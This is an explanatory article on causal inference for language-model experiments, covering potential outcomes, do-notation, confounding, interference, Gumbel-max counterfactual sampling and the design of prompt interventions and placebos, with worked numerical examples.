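# Estimating the average causal effect of an intervention on a language model

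## What is a treatment effect, and how does the idea apply to a language model?

A treatment effect is the difference between the outcome with an intervention and what the outcome would have been without it. Statisticians developed the idea for crop experiments, and researchers later applied it to medicine, education and economics. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on language models (programs that generate text a piece at a time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude). They change one thing, such as a sentence in the model's instructions, run the model on a set of problems with and without the change, and report how much the results differ. They usually want to estimate the average treatment effect (ATE), which is the mean difference the change makes across all the problems they care about.

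Suppose a team wants to know whether a model solves more maths problems when its instructions include the sentence "check your answer before finishing". The team picks 50 problems. The model attempts each one once without the sentence (the control condition) and once with it (the treatment), and a person reads all 100 solutions and labels each one valid or not. The model gets 20 problems right in control and 26 under treatment:

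| | Right under treatment | Wrong under treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in control | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Wrong in control | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 26 | 24 | 50 |

The share of valid solutions rises from 0.40 to 0.52, so the estimated effect is +0.12, or 12 percentage points. The two cells where the runs disagree give the same number. The model solved 9 problems only with the treatment and 3 only without it, and (9 − 3)/50 = 0.12.

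The +0.12 is easy to calculate, but defining what it estimates takes more care because the team never saw the same attempt both with and without the instruction.

### Potential outcomes

Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Potential Outcomes*, a lecture for the university course Princeton's *Empirical Research Methods for CS* (2026), sets out notation that fits this situation. Let i number the problems and r number the runs, where a run is one attempt by the model at one problem. Each run (i,r) has a treatment T(i,r), which is 1 if the model received the added instruction and 0 if it did not. It also has an outcome Y(i,r), which is 1 for a valid solution and 0 otherwise. Then there are two potential outcomes:

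- Y1(i,r) is the result the run would have with the instruction.
- Y0(i,r) is the result the run would have without it.

Every run has both potential outcomes, Y1 and Y0, but the team sees only Y1 if it treated the run and only Y0 if it did not. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the textbook Causal Inference: The Mixtape, writes this as the "switching equation", Y = T × Y1 + (1 − T) × Y0, where Y is the outcome the team sees and T is 1 for a treated run and 0 for an untreated one.

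The effect of the instruction on a single run is Y1(i,r) − Y0(i,r). It equals +1 if the instruction turns a failure into a success, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. Nobody can observe this effect because one of the two terms is always missing. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

How serious the problem is depends on what is being studied. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, compared a child with a light switch. A fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend that year on the standard one, so the effect on that child can never be known. Most people who flick a light switch and see the light come on would say they know what the switch does. They are assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and they would be less sure if the light had been going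 on and off by itself all evening.

A language model is in some ways closer to the switch. The team can start each attempt in a fresh conversation, so the control attempt leaves no memory that could affect the treated one. But models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs on the same problem in the same condition can end differently, as with the flickering light. If the treated run succeeds and the control run fails, the difference may be due to the instruction or just to chance.

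Averaging over many runs takes the luck out. The problem-level effect is the difference in the model's expected score on one problem:

τ(i) = E[Y1(i,r) | i] − E[Y0(i,r) | i]

Here E means the expected value, or long-run average, and "| i" means that the problem stays fixed while the runs vary. If the model solves a problem in 40% of control runs and 60% of treated runs, the problem-level effect is +0.20. With one independent run in each condition, the team has a 36% chance of seeing a gain (wrong in control and right under treatment, 0.6 × 0.6), a 16% chance of a loss (0.4 × 0.4), and a 48% chance of no change. So the 9 gains in the table don't show that the instruction "fixes" those problems, and it may help on average with some of the 3 lost problems.

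The ATE is the mean of the run-level effects over all problems and runs, with every problem counting equally:

ATE = E[Y1 − Y0] = E[Y1] − E[Y0]

The second equality holds because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means. It is useful because the left side refers to pairs that nobody can observe, while the right side refers to two separate averages, and the team can learn about the first from treated runs and the second from control runs. The team can then estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect for a particular unit, which Holland called the statistical solution to the fundamental problem.

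The *estimand* is the quantity the team wants to know, which is the ATE over the population of problems that the 50 represent, with this model, this instruction and this standard of validity. The *estimator* is the rule for calculating an answer from data, here the share of valid solutions among treated runs minus the share among control runs. The *estimate* is the result, +0.12. If the team drew another 50 problems, or reran the same 50, the estimate would probably change, but the estimand and the estimator would not.

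The estimated effect can vary a lot by chance when there is little data. Horta Ribeiro's illustration has five problems, one run of each per condition, and a change that does nothing. This is like tossing two coins five times each and comparing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the two counts differ about three times in four, so an experiment this small would usually show some effect where there is none. The standard error describes the typical size of such errors.

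### Observing is not setting

The team in the example decided which runs got the instruction. A company with millions of logged conversations could instead compare those in which users asked for something with those in which they didn't, without running an experiment. Horta Ribeiro points out that this comparison can go wrong because people may be more likely to ask for step-by-step reasoning when the problem is hard.

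To see how bad this can get, suppose a log holds 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones. Asking the model to reason step by step raises its success rate by 10 percentage points on both kinds, but users ask for it on 100 of the easy problems and 900 of the hard ones.

| Problems | Request | Runs | Valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Plain | 900 | 720 (80%) |
| Easy | Step by step | 100 | 90 (90%) |
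| Hard | Plain | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Hard | Step by step | 900 | 270 (30%) |

The model would succeed in 60% of runs if every run were set to step by step and in 50% if every run were set to plain, so the true ATE is +0.10. In the whole log, however, it succeeds in 360 of 1,000 step-by-step runs and 740 of 1,000 plain ones. The raw difference is 0.36 − 0.74 = −0.38, which makes step-by-step reasoning appear very harmful.

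The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced notation for this distinction. E[Y | T=1] is the average outcome among runs in which T happened to be 1. E[Y | do(T=1)] is the average outcome if someone outside the system makes T equal 1 in every run. In this notation the average effect is

ATE = E[Y | do(T=1)] − E[Y | do(T=0)]

and in the log it is +0.10, while E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] is −0.38.

Equations give the do-operator an exact meaning. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) describes a system as a list of variables, each with an equation for how the others determine it. For the log, one equation would determine the user's request from the difficulty of the problem and the user's habits. A second would determine the outcome from the request, the difficulty and chance. Intervening means replacing the first equation with the constant T = 1 and leaving the second unchanged.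 Difficulty then still affects whether the model succeeds, but no longer affects which prompt it gets.

An analyst could correct the estimate from this log by comparing easy problems with easy ones and hard problems with hard ones, which gives +0.10 both times. This works because the table records difficulty, and difficulty is the only thing that affects the users' choice. Real logs rarely record difficulty, and users' choices also depend on many things that no log records.

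This is an old problem in economics. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, collected prices and sales ranks for 9,212 toy cars on Amazon and found almost no relation between price and sales, or even a slightly positive one. A seller who raised the price of a given toy would still lose customers, but the comparison across toys doesn't show this loss because a well-known brand or a character from a popular TV show can raise both a toy's price and its sales.

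A raw comparison can also mislead when treatments are chosen carefully and with good information. *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* describes ten imaginary cancer patients for whom surgery adds 0.6 years of life on average compared with chemotherapy. A perfect doctor, who knows both potential outcomes for every patient, gives each the better treatment. The surgery patients then live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4, so the raw difference is −0.4 years. It differs from the true effect because the doctor's choices make the two groups different.

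### Where the framework comes from

The idea of potential outcomes largely began with agricultural experiments. In 1923 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a paper in Polish on comparing crop varieties. Dabrowska and Speed much later translated part of it into English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed, 1990). Neyman imagined a field of plots and assigned each plot an "unknown potential yield" for every variety. A farmer can sow only one variety on a plot, so only one of that plot's yields can be observed. Neyman represented this with one urn for each variety, each holding one ball for every plot. When a plot's ball is drawn from one urn, the balls for that plot disappear from all the others. The aim was to compare the varieties' average yields over the whole field, which is the ATE with plots in place of problems.

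*Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974) extended the idea to studies where the treatment was not assigned at random. Rubin advised randomising whenever possible, but accepting carefully controlled data from other studies as a reasonable and often necessary substitute. Holland credited this paper with first applying the ideas to the study of causation, but added that Rubin would trace them to the statistician R. A. Fisher.

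Holland's 1986 article also stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, a point that reports on language models often leave vague. In the running example, +0.12 is the effect of adding "check your answer before finishing" compared with adding no sentence. The effect might well be larger if the control were an instruction to answer as fast as possible, and smaller if it were an instruction to work carefully.

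Pearl started from diagrams and systems of equations, and his 1995 paper already explained how they relate to Rubin's model. The potential outcome Y1 is the value that the equation for Y gives when T is set to 1. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) states that the probability of an outcome under do(X=x) equals the probability that the potential outcome for x takes that value. The two formulas for the ATE given above therefore express the same quantity in different notation. Potential outcomes are more convenient for discussing individual runs, and the do-operator for discussing which variables determine which others.

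### Step-by-step prompting as an experiment

Horta Ribeiro's lecture applies these ideas to a well-known result about language models. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer made models much better at reasoning tasks. With text-davinci-002, a long-outdated OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems. The phrase leads the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

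Kojima reported this as a gain in benchmark scores. Horta Ribeiro points out that it was also an experiment. The standard prompt is the control, the step-by-step prompt is the treatment, a correct answer is the outcome, and the gains of 0.61 on MultiArith and about 0.30 on GSM8K are estimates of an ATE. Holland's remark about relative causes applies here too, because the effect is that of reasoning first compared with answering immediately. In the lecture's example, a question about how many of a juggler's 16 balls are blue golf balls, the control prompt ends with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which pushes the model to produce a number at once.

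The lecture then sketches a fuller version using MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems, with 30 runs per problem under each prompt, or 30,000 runs in total. Horta Ribeiro notes that this is impossible in a vaccine trial, where each person either gets the vaccine or does not, whereas researchers can run a model on the same problem under both prompts as often as their budget allows. Repeated runs also make it practical to estimate the effect on a single problem. If the model solves a problem in 12 of 30 control runs and 18 of 30 treated runs, the estimated effect for that problem is +0.20. With one run per condition, as in the example with 50 problems, the estimate for any single problem can only be −1, 0 or +1.

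This design also avoids the trouble with the logs. Every problem appears equally often under each prompt, so no prompt gets a larger share of the hard problems, and the run number r is an arbitrary label unrelated to the problem's difficulty. Horta Ribeiro still needs assumptions to get from the difference in observed success rates to the ATE. One is that the result of a run does not depend on which prompts the other runs received.

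## When is a difference between two sets of runs a causal effect?

The team with the 50 maths problems has two averages, 0.52 for the treated runs and 0.40 for the control runs. The ATE is about potential outcomes, and half of those are always missing. Four assumptions connect the two:

- *No interference*: the outcome of a run does not depend on which condition the other runs received.
- *Consistency*: a treated run shows its Y1 and a control run shows its Y0.
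- *Exchangeability*: a run's potential outcomes are independent of the condition it received, so the control runs would have done as well as the treated runs if they had received the instruction too.
- *Positivity*: runs of every kind have some chance of ending up in each condition.

Horta Ribeiro gets from the ATE to something the team can calculate in three steps:

ATE = E[Y1 − Y0]

= E[Y1] − E[Y0], as in the previous section

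= E[Y1 | T=1] − E[Y0 | T=0], by exchangeability

= E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0], by consistency

The third line replaces the average of Y1 over all runs with its average over the treated runs alone. Exchangeability allows this because the treated runs are as likely to succeed as the rest would be under the same prompt. This step also requires positivity, because without treated runs there would be no outcomes to average. The fourth line replaces the potential outcomes with the outcomes the team recorded.

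The first line already assumes no interference, because its notation gives each run only two possible outcomes, one for each condition. If a run's outcome also depended on the other runs' conditions, it could differ under each of the 2^100 ways to divide the team's 100 runs between the two conditions.

The log of user conversations in the previous section fails exchangeability, but it satisfies a weaker version: among problems of equal difficulty, whether the user asked for step-by-step reasoning is independent of the potential outcomes. Comparing runs within each difficulty group therefore estimates the causal effect for that group, provided that positivity holds there. If no user had ever asked for step-by-step reasoning on an easy problem, the log would hold no evidence about its effect on easy problems. An analyst can check the log for such gaps, but De Lara (2023) points out in *A clarification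 on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* that nobody can test exchangeability, because that would require both potential outcomes of the same unit.

### How a model experiment can break the assumptions

Giving both conditions the same 50 problems balances difficulty but not timing. Suppose the team does all the control runs on Monday, the company hosting the model updates it on Wednesday, and the team does all the treated runs on Thursday. If the update alone raises the success rate from 0.40 to 0.46, it accounts for half of the +0.12 difference. Exchangeability fails because Thursday's runs would have done better even without the instruction. Positivity also fails within each model version, because the old version has no treated runs and the new one has no control runs. No later analysis of these runs can separate the effect of the instruction from that of the update.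 The team can avoid the problem by using a fixed version of the model, or reduce it by alternating between conditions.

A model's answers can change a lot between versions. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had OpenAI models answer a Bank of England survey while playing people of a given age, income and region. With no price information in the prompt, the models' average estimate of current inflation was about 3 percentage points higher for each year later the model was released, even among models with the same stated training cutoff. In the main experiment, which used a single model, adding recent price rises to the prompt raised the average estimate by 7.6 points. Comparing a treated group on one model with a control group on a model released a year earlier could therefore add an error about 40% as large as the effect.

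Interference arises when runs share something. Suppose an agent (a model that can use tools and edit files) works on the 50 problems, and all its runs use the same folder. A treated run saves its solution there, and the control run on the same problem later opens the file. If this turns 5 of the 30 control failures into successes, the control total rises from 20 to 25 and the estimated effect falls from +0.12 to +0.02. A memory feature that carries notes from one conversation to the next can do the same. Interference can also make the estimate too high, as when an agent in a control run installs a missing program that the treated run then uses. Shuffling the order of the runs doesn't fix this, because it only changes which runs affect which. The team has to start every run from an identical copy of the environment, with memory off.

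Consistency can fail if, for example, the software cuts the added sentence from long prompts, because some runs with T = 1 then never received the treatment. Consistency also requires the treatment to be defined precisely enough that "the outcome under treatment" has one meaning. Positivity usually holds by design in an experiment, but it fails if the treatment is a long text that pushes the longest problems over the model's input limit. The team can then estimate an effect only for the shorter problems.

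### When potential outcomes and do-notation agree

The previous section treated the potential outcome Y1 as the value that Y takes under do(T=1). De Lara shows that no theorem requires this definition. Pearl's approach starts from equations that determine what every unit would do under either condition. Rubin's approach starts from the potential outcomes themselves and puts assumptions on them. Consistency fixes Y1 for the treated units but doesn't constrain it for the untreated ones.

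The difference matters when the treatment changes something that the analyst then holds fixed. In De Lara's example, T is a job candidate's gender, X is work experience and Y is a recruiter's score:

X = αT + U_X

Y = X + βT + U_Y

U_X and U_Y stand for everything else that affects experience and score. Under do(T=1), a candidate's gender changes and experience changes with it, so the total effect on the score is α + β. A second analyst assumes exchangeability among candidates with equal experience and compares men and women who have the same experience. This comparison gives β, the direct effect, because it removes the part of the effect that runs through experience. Either effect is legitimate to estimate, depending on the question.

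The same thing could easily happen with the maths problems. Suppose that adding "check your answer before finishing" raises the success rate by 12 percentage points, 10 by making solutions longer and 2 in other ways. An analyst who compares only solutions of equal length would report an effect of 2 points instead of 12.

De Lara proves that the two approaches give the same average effects if positivity holds, the potential outcomes are exchangeable given the covariates (the background variables such as X), and the outcome doesn't affect the treatment or the covariates. The remaining influences on the outcome must also be independent of those on the treatment and covariates. The most important condition is that the treatment must not change any covariate. An experiment that adjusts only for features of the problem, such as its topic or difficulty, satisfies this condition because those features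 exist before the model sees a prompt.

Even then, the two approaches agree only on the distribution of each potential outcome separately, and they can still give different joint distributions of Y1 and Y0. De Lara builds a case in which do-interventions raise every unit's outcome by exactly 1. Another set of potential outcomes fits the same observations and gives the same average effect of 1, but its effect varies across units and is negative for about 31% of them.

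### An untouched run is not always a control

Some papers on language models define the effect with a different baseline. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as E[Y | do(X)] − E[Y], where X is the model's chain of thought and E[Y] is the average outcome when nobody intervenes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) instead defines the effect for an intervention that takes the value 0 or 1, so the researcher sets the condition on both sides of the comparison.

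The two definitions agree for the added sentence because the model sees it only when the team adds it, so every untouched run has T = 0. They disagree for the user log, where half of the runs already used step-by-step reasoning and the overall success rate was 0.55. Setting every run to step-by-step reasoning would give a success rate of 0.60, so the effect is +0.05 compared with the untouched runs, but +0.10 compared with a plain request.

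With a chain of thought, the act of inserting text can itself affect the answer. Bao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, add large numbers. It got 67.4% right when it wrote its reasoning and answer in the ordinary way. Accuracy was 78.2% in the control condition, where the researchers supplied the reasoning the model had produced by default, and 76.8% when they supplied correct reasoning instead. Correct reasoning therefore lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the control, but it would have appeared to raise accuracy by 9.4 points compared with the untouched run. Bao and colleagues used the control for their reported effects, which is a better comparison than the one in their formula because the researchers supplied the reasoning in both conditions.

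### The outcome that stays unseen

Anesti and colleagues argue that experiments on simulated people do not need the potential-outcomes framework, because a researcher can always observe the same subject with and without the treatment. They write the effect on one subject as g(1; x) − g(0; x), where g is the model's answer and x is the description of the person in the prompt.

Anesti and colleagues are right that no outcome is missing if the model is deterministic, because the researcher can ask with the price information, ask again without it, and subtract. They did most of their analysis at temperature 0, which makes the model pick the most probable next word each time, so their claim nearly holds there, although hosted models sometimes vary slightly even at this setting. But g(1; x) and g(0; x) are still potential outcomes even when both can be observed, and the effect is still a comparison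 between them.

They also ran the model at temperature 1.5, where its choice of words is much more random. The difference between two answers then reflects both the effect of the price information and chance, as with the maths problems. Nobody has observed how the same run would have ended under the other prompt.

This leaves a lot unknown. Suppose the true success rates are exactly 0.40 in control and 0.52 under treatment. A run is "helped" if it would fail in control and succeed under treatment, and "harmed" if the reverse is true. The share helped minus the share harmed must equal 0.12, but the shares themselves can vary widely:

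| How the two outcomes of a run go together | Helped | Harmed | Right either way | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As closely as possible | 0.12 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Independently | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.208 | 0.288 |
| As oppositely as possible | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |

An ATE of +0.12 is possible both if the instruction never harms a run and if it ruins every run that would otherwise have succeeded.

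If the model always succeeded or always failed on a given problem in a given condition, the 9 gains and 3 losses in the team's results would mean that the intervention helped 18% of runs and harmed 6%. Suppose instead that the model always solves 14 of the problems, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 24 in 25% of control runs and 50% of treated runs. With one independent run per condition, those 24 problems produce on average 9 gains (24 × 0.50 × 0.75) and 3 losses (24 × 0.25 × 0.50), the same as in the team's table. The true share of runs helped could then be anywhere from 12% to 24%, and the share harmed anywhere from 0% to 12%. More runs per problem would give more precise estimates of the 25% and the 50% but wouldn't narrow either range.

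### Giving both conditions the same random numbers

A researcher who controls the source of randomness can go further. At each step a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate program, the sampler, draws one. In Gumbel-max sampling the sampler takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a random number from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, and picks the token with the highest total:

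token = argmax over t of {log p(t) + U(t)}

Each token is then chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness in the run comes from the numbers U, and the prompt and the model fix everything else. The researcher can therefore save U, change the prompt and reuse U to determine what the same run would have produced under the other condition.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that generates text naming blue as its favourite colour and adding that blue is the colour of the sea. If a researcher changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with fresh random numbers, the text may go on to something unrelated. With the original numbers, it continues that purple is the colour of lavender. To reuse those numbers correctly, the software must keep track of token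 positions as well as the random seed (the number that starts the random generator), because the second run begins partway through the text and each random number would otherwise be used for the wrong token.

Gumbel-max sampling also has a property called counterfactual stability. If the sampler reuses the same random numbers, it can switch from one token to another only if the second token's probability has risen relative to the first's. For example, suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If a change in the prompt raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the sampler will pick A again.

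Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use shared random numbers to compare models. Their intervention, do(M=m), swaps the model and keeps the prompt and random numbers fixed. They show that sharing random numbers doesn't change each model's success rate, or therefore the average difference, but does change how often both models succeed on the same run. For a question with two possible one-token answers, they derive the exact shares of gains and losses. If the success rates are 0.40 and 0.52, independent runs give 31.2% gains and 19.2% losses (second row of the table above), while shared numbers with counterfactual stability give 12% gains and no losses (first row). A full maths solution is much longer than one token, so the result of no losses may not hold there.

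Sharing random numbers can also reduce random error. In these experiments it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75% when the models were similar, but made almost no difference when they were very different. Sharing can also change a measure that depends on how outcomes are paired. In contests judged by GPT-4o, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place when their runs were independent, but only the original came first when they shared random numbers.

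If nobody saved the random numbers, a researcher can still reconstruct plausible ones. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) take a finished text, draw random numbers that would have made the model write it, and feed them to an altered model. They tested this on a version of GPT-2 that had been edited, using other researchers' method, to place the Louvre in Rome. They started with 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris. Of the regenerated sentences, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still said Paris, and unrelated details often changed as well. *Gumbel Machine*, a 2026 paper, uses a similar method to generate altered versions of student writing.

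All these counterfactuals depend on the choice of sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that two causal models can predict the same results for every possible intervention but different counterfactual outcomes for a particular run. They chose Gumbel noise because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that, as a result, the method always makes the token the model originally produced more likely in the counterfactual.

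The same two success rates are compatible with very different effects on individual runs. Suppose a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decides each run, and a control run succeeds when u is below 0.40. If a treated run succeeds when u is below 0.52, the treatment helps 12% of runs and harms none. If a treated run instead succeeds when u is above 0.48, the treatment helps 52% and harms 40%. Both rules give success rates of 0.40 in control and 0.52 under treatment, so no experiment that records only one outcome per run can tell them apart.

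Knowing which sampler the software uses does not settle the choice between such rules. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, already uses the Gumbel-max method. A team that runs its own model could replay each control run with the same random numbers and the instruction added, then list the runs that improved. The list would be accurate for that sampler, but another sampler with the same probabilities could produce a different list, so the list would depend on the sampler as well as on the instruction's effect on the model. The matching also becomes less exact in long solutions, because the random numbers are tied to positions in the text. If the treated solution has one extra word near the start, every later number applies to a different part of the argument.

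## What exactly is changed when a model is treated?

In the running example, do(T=1) means that the team's software adds five words to the prompt. Researchers also intervene at other points, from the numbers in a problem to the data used in training, and the practical steps and the right control differ a lot:

| What the researcher sets | What do(T=1) means in practice | A reasonable control |
|---|---|---|
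| Prompt | Add or reword an instruction | The same prompt with a neutral sentence of equal length |
| Problem | Swap its numbers or its story | A swap that leaves the correct answer the same |
| Chain of thought | Insert altered reasoning and let the model answer | The model's own reasoning, inserted in the same way |
| Internal component | Switch it off or replace its values during the run | The same operation on random components of equal size |
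| Training data | Edit or delete documents, then train again | Train again from the same point on the original documents |

### The effect belongs to the edit

The team estimated that adding five particular words to the prompt raises the success rate by 12 percentage points, which doesn't establish that checking answers has this effect. The words are an instruction to check the answer, but they also make the prompt longer and hint that the problem is easy to get wrong. A treatment with several active parts is called a compound treatment. Its ATE is well defined, but the ATE alone doesn't show which part produced the effect.

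An experiment on polite prompts shows how hard it is to change only one thing about a prompt. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) took 20,000 real messages to GPT-4 and had GPT-4-Turbo label each one polite or non-polite, then rewrite it in the opposite tone. They kept the 15,961 pairs whose lengths differed by at most five tokens, ran both versions, and measured the length of the reply, which matters to companies that pay by the token. Replies averaged 483.4 tokens for polite prompts and 495.7 for non-polite ones, a difference of −12.4. They report an effect of −14.4 because their regression holds prompt length constant.

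The −12.4 is the effect of the whole rewrite, including the 2.0 tokens that making the prompts polite added on average. The −14.4 is meant to be the effect of tone at equal length. In the regression, each extra token in the prompt goes with about one extra token in the reply, which accounts for the gap between the two figures. The −14.4 is correct only if polite words lengthen the reply as much as other extra words do.

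Politeness is also confounded with authorship. GPT-4-Turbo labelled only 20.8% of the original messages polite, so in about four pairs out of five a person wrote the non-polite version and a model wrote the polite one. Any other change the model habitually makes when rewriting can then look like an effect of politeness. Alavi and colleagues reviewed 100 of the pairs that broke the five-token limit and found that most of the rewrites had also corrected grammatical errors. The limit excludes pairs with large corrections, but small corrections can still fit within five tokens.

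Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy for this in *RATE*. They wanted to know how much a feature such as positive sentiment changes the score a reward model gives to a language model's reply. GPT-4o's rewrites changed the sentiment but also nearly always fixed typos, so the researchers had each text rewritten twice and compared the two rewrites with each other.

For example, suppose a gloomy review full of typos scores 4, and the reward model gives 2 extra points for a cheerful tone and 1 for clean spelling. The cheerful rewrite scores 7, so comparing it with the original gives an effect of +3. Rewriting the cheerful version to be gloomy again gives a clean gloomy text that scores 5, and 7 − 5 = +2, which is the effect of tone alone. In symbols, the estimate for a text y that starts without the feature is

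R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

where Re(y, w) is the text rewritten to have the feature (w = 1) or lack it (w = 0), and R is the score. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is unbiased under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their contribution to the score must simply add to that of the feature. The first assumption fails if, say, cheerful rewrites tend to be longer than gloomy ones. Checking the rewrites helps, but *VoirDire*, a paper on language models as judges, warns that a rewrite may pass the checks and still change content it should have preserved (*VoirDire* (2026) models such changes as an added error).

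An edit can also produce text that the model would almost never write. If a researcher changes a 7 to a 9 in the middle of the model's reasoning, the model has to continue from a line it might have produced once in a million runs. The edit's effect is real, but it may be a poor guide to what happens when the model makes its own mistakes.

### Placebos and several wordings

In medicine, a placebo separates the effect of a drug from the effect of taking a pill. The team could do the same by running the 50 problems a third time with an irrelevant sentence such as "remember that today is Tuesday", which is also five words long. Suppose the model then solves 24 problems. It solved 20 with no added sentence and 26 with the instruction to check, so the effect of +0.12 splits into +0.08 for adding the irrelevant sentence and +0.04 for replacing it with the instruction.

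Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, ran a more elaborate version. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 50 tasks and a command-line tool that always failed. After repeated failures, their software inserted one of five messages or none, and they recorded whether the model abandoned the task:

| Message | Tasks abandoned, out of 50 |
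|---|---|
| None | 4 (8%) |
| Technical notice, impersonal | 4 (8%) |
| Technical notice, first person | 6 (12%) |
| Reassurance, impersonal | 7 (14%) |
| Reassurance, first person | 18 (36%) |
| First-person reassurance, words scrambled | 4 (8%) |

The scrambled message contains the same words as the first-person reassurance, so the words alone don't explain the 28-point effect. The two notices and the two intact reassurances form a *factorial* design, which varies two features separately. First-person wording adds 4 points to a technical notice and 22 points to reassurance. Santana and Vico conclude that the full effect needs both features. The evidence for this is fairly thin, since their test for an interaction on the number of attempts gave p = 0.046, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05.

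Both reassuring messages tell the model that it may stop, while the technical notices only suggest trying something else. Since the outcome is whether the model stops, some of the effect labeled "reassurance" may be an effect of permission. Permission can't be the whole explanation, because the model abandoned only 14% of tasks after the impersonal reassurance, which also allowed it to stop. A technical notice that allowed the model to stop would help separate the effect of permission from that of reassurance.

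A placebo can have effects of its own. In the same experiment, the model gave the scrambled text more attention (the weight it puts on earlier text as it writes) than any other message. A placebo can also be faulty. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested whether small coding models repair their errors better with prompts tailored to the error. The placebo was supposed to keep the task and layout but replace the useful facts with empty content. The pilot version accidentally destroyed the task, which could have made the real prompt look better than it was. The researchers recorded the defect and amended their registered plan. Their safeguards included an automatic byte-by-byte comparison of the prompts and a search for forbidden words.

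Even a good placebo doesn't show whether another wording would work. Suppose the team tries five wordings of an instruction to check the answer and finds effects of +0.12, +0.06, +0.04, 0 and −0.02. The average, +0.04, is a better estimate of the effect of asking for a check than the first wording's +0.12. A claim about a concept, such as asking for a check, therefore needs a sample of wordings as well as problems.

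### Changing the numbers or the story

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) applies the do-operator to the math problem itself. In one example, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, and the model must say how many he will have. Changing the numbers to 10 and 20 changes the correct answer from 25 to 30, so the model's answer should change too. Changing them to 10 and 15 leaves the correct answer at 25, so the model's answer should stay the same. The first kind of change measures the total effect of the numbers. The second measures their direct effect, meaning any influence on the model's answer that doesn't go through the correct answer.

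One measure counts how often the model's answer changes, whether or not it was right. A high total effect is good, but a high direct effect is bad because it means the model often changed its answer when it should have kept it. For GPT-3 Davinci-003, a long-outdated OpenAI model, the direct effect was 0.17 on problems with two numbers and 0.87 on problems with three.

Changing the wording was less precise. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the whole story with another that required the same arithmetic, which could also change the length and vocabulary. They couldn't change the arithmetic, for example from addition to subtraction, without changing the text too, so they compared the effect of changing both with the effect of changing only the text.

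### Telling a model to assume mastery

In *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators*, Okita (2026) makes a more ambitious claim for a prompt. The CIKA method tells a model "Assume mastery of" a named mathematical concept and treats this as do(mastery = 1). Okita's premise is that a model may know a theorem without using it. If the prompt raises the success rate, Okita infers that the model had the knowledge but had not activated it.

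The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, and 67 problems from the harder levels of the MATH training set. Okita chose problems that the model solved 10% to 50% of the time without help. Each problem had 3 to 15 candidate concepts, drawn from a search of a large collection of maths problems and from written solutions. The model attempted the problem ten times with each concept in the prompt, and the estimated effect was its success rate on those attempts minus its rate without the concept. As a negative control, Okita used a concept from an unrelated field, such as the Angle Bisector Theorem for an algebra problem.

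| | Mean effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept with the highest estimate on each problem | +0.219 | 0.028 |
| Unrelated concept | +0.039 | 0.027 |
| Difference | +0.181 | 0.026 |

The top concept did better than the unrelated one on 52 of the 67 problems. On average, 42% of a problem's candidate concepts had a positive estimated effect. Some prompts appeared to do harm. In several cases the model failed all ten runs on a problem it sometimes solved without help, and the lowest estimate was −0.500. Okita argues that an empty hint might not help but would be unlikely to make every run fail, so these cases suggest that the prompt changes how the model uses the concept.

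Part of the causal argument is sound. Okita's procedure chooses which concept goes into each prompt and runs the same problem with and without it, so the problem's difficulty can't confound the comparison. The prompt is therefore an intervention on the text the model reads. But Okita never measures the model's mastery of the concept, and assumes that the prompt has roughly the same effect as setting mastery directly would. Naming a concept taken from a written solution also hints at the method to use, which could help a model that had already mastered the concept but hadn't thought to apply it.

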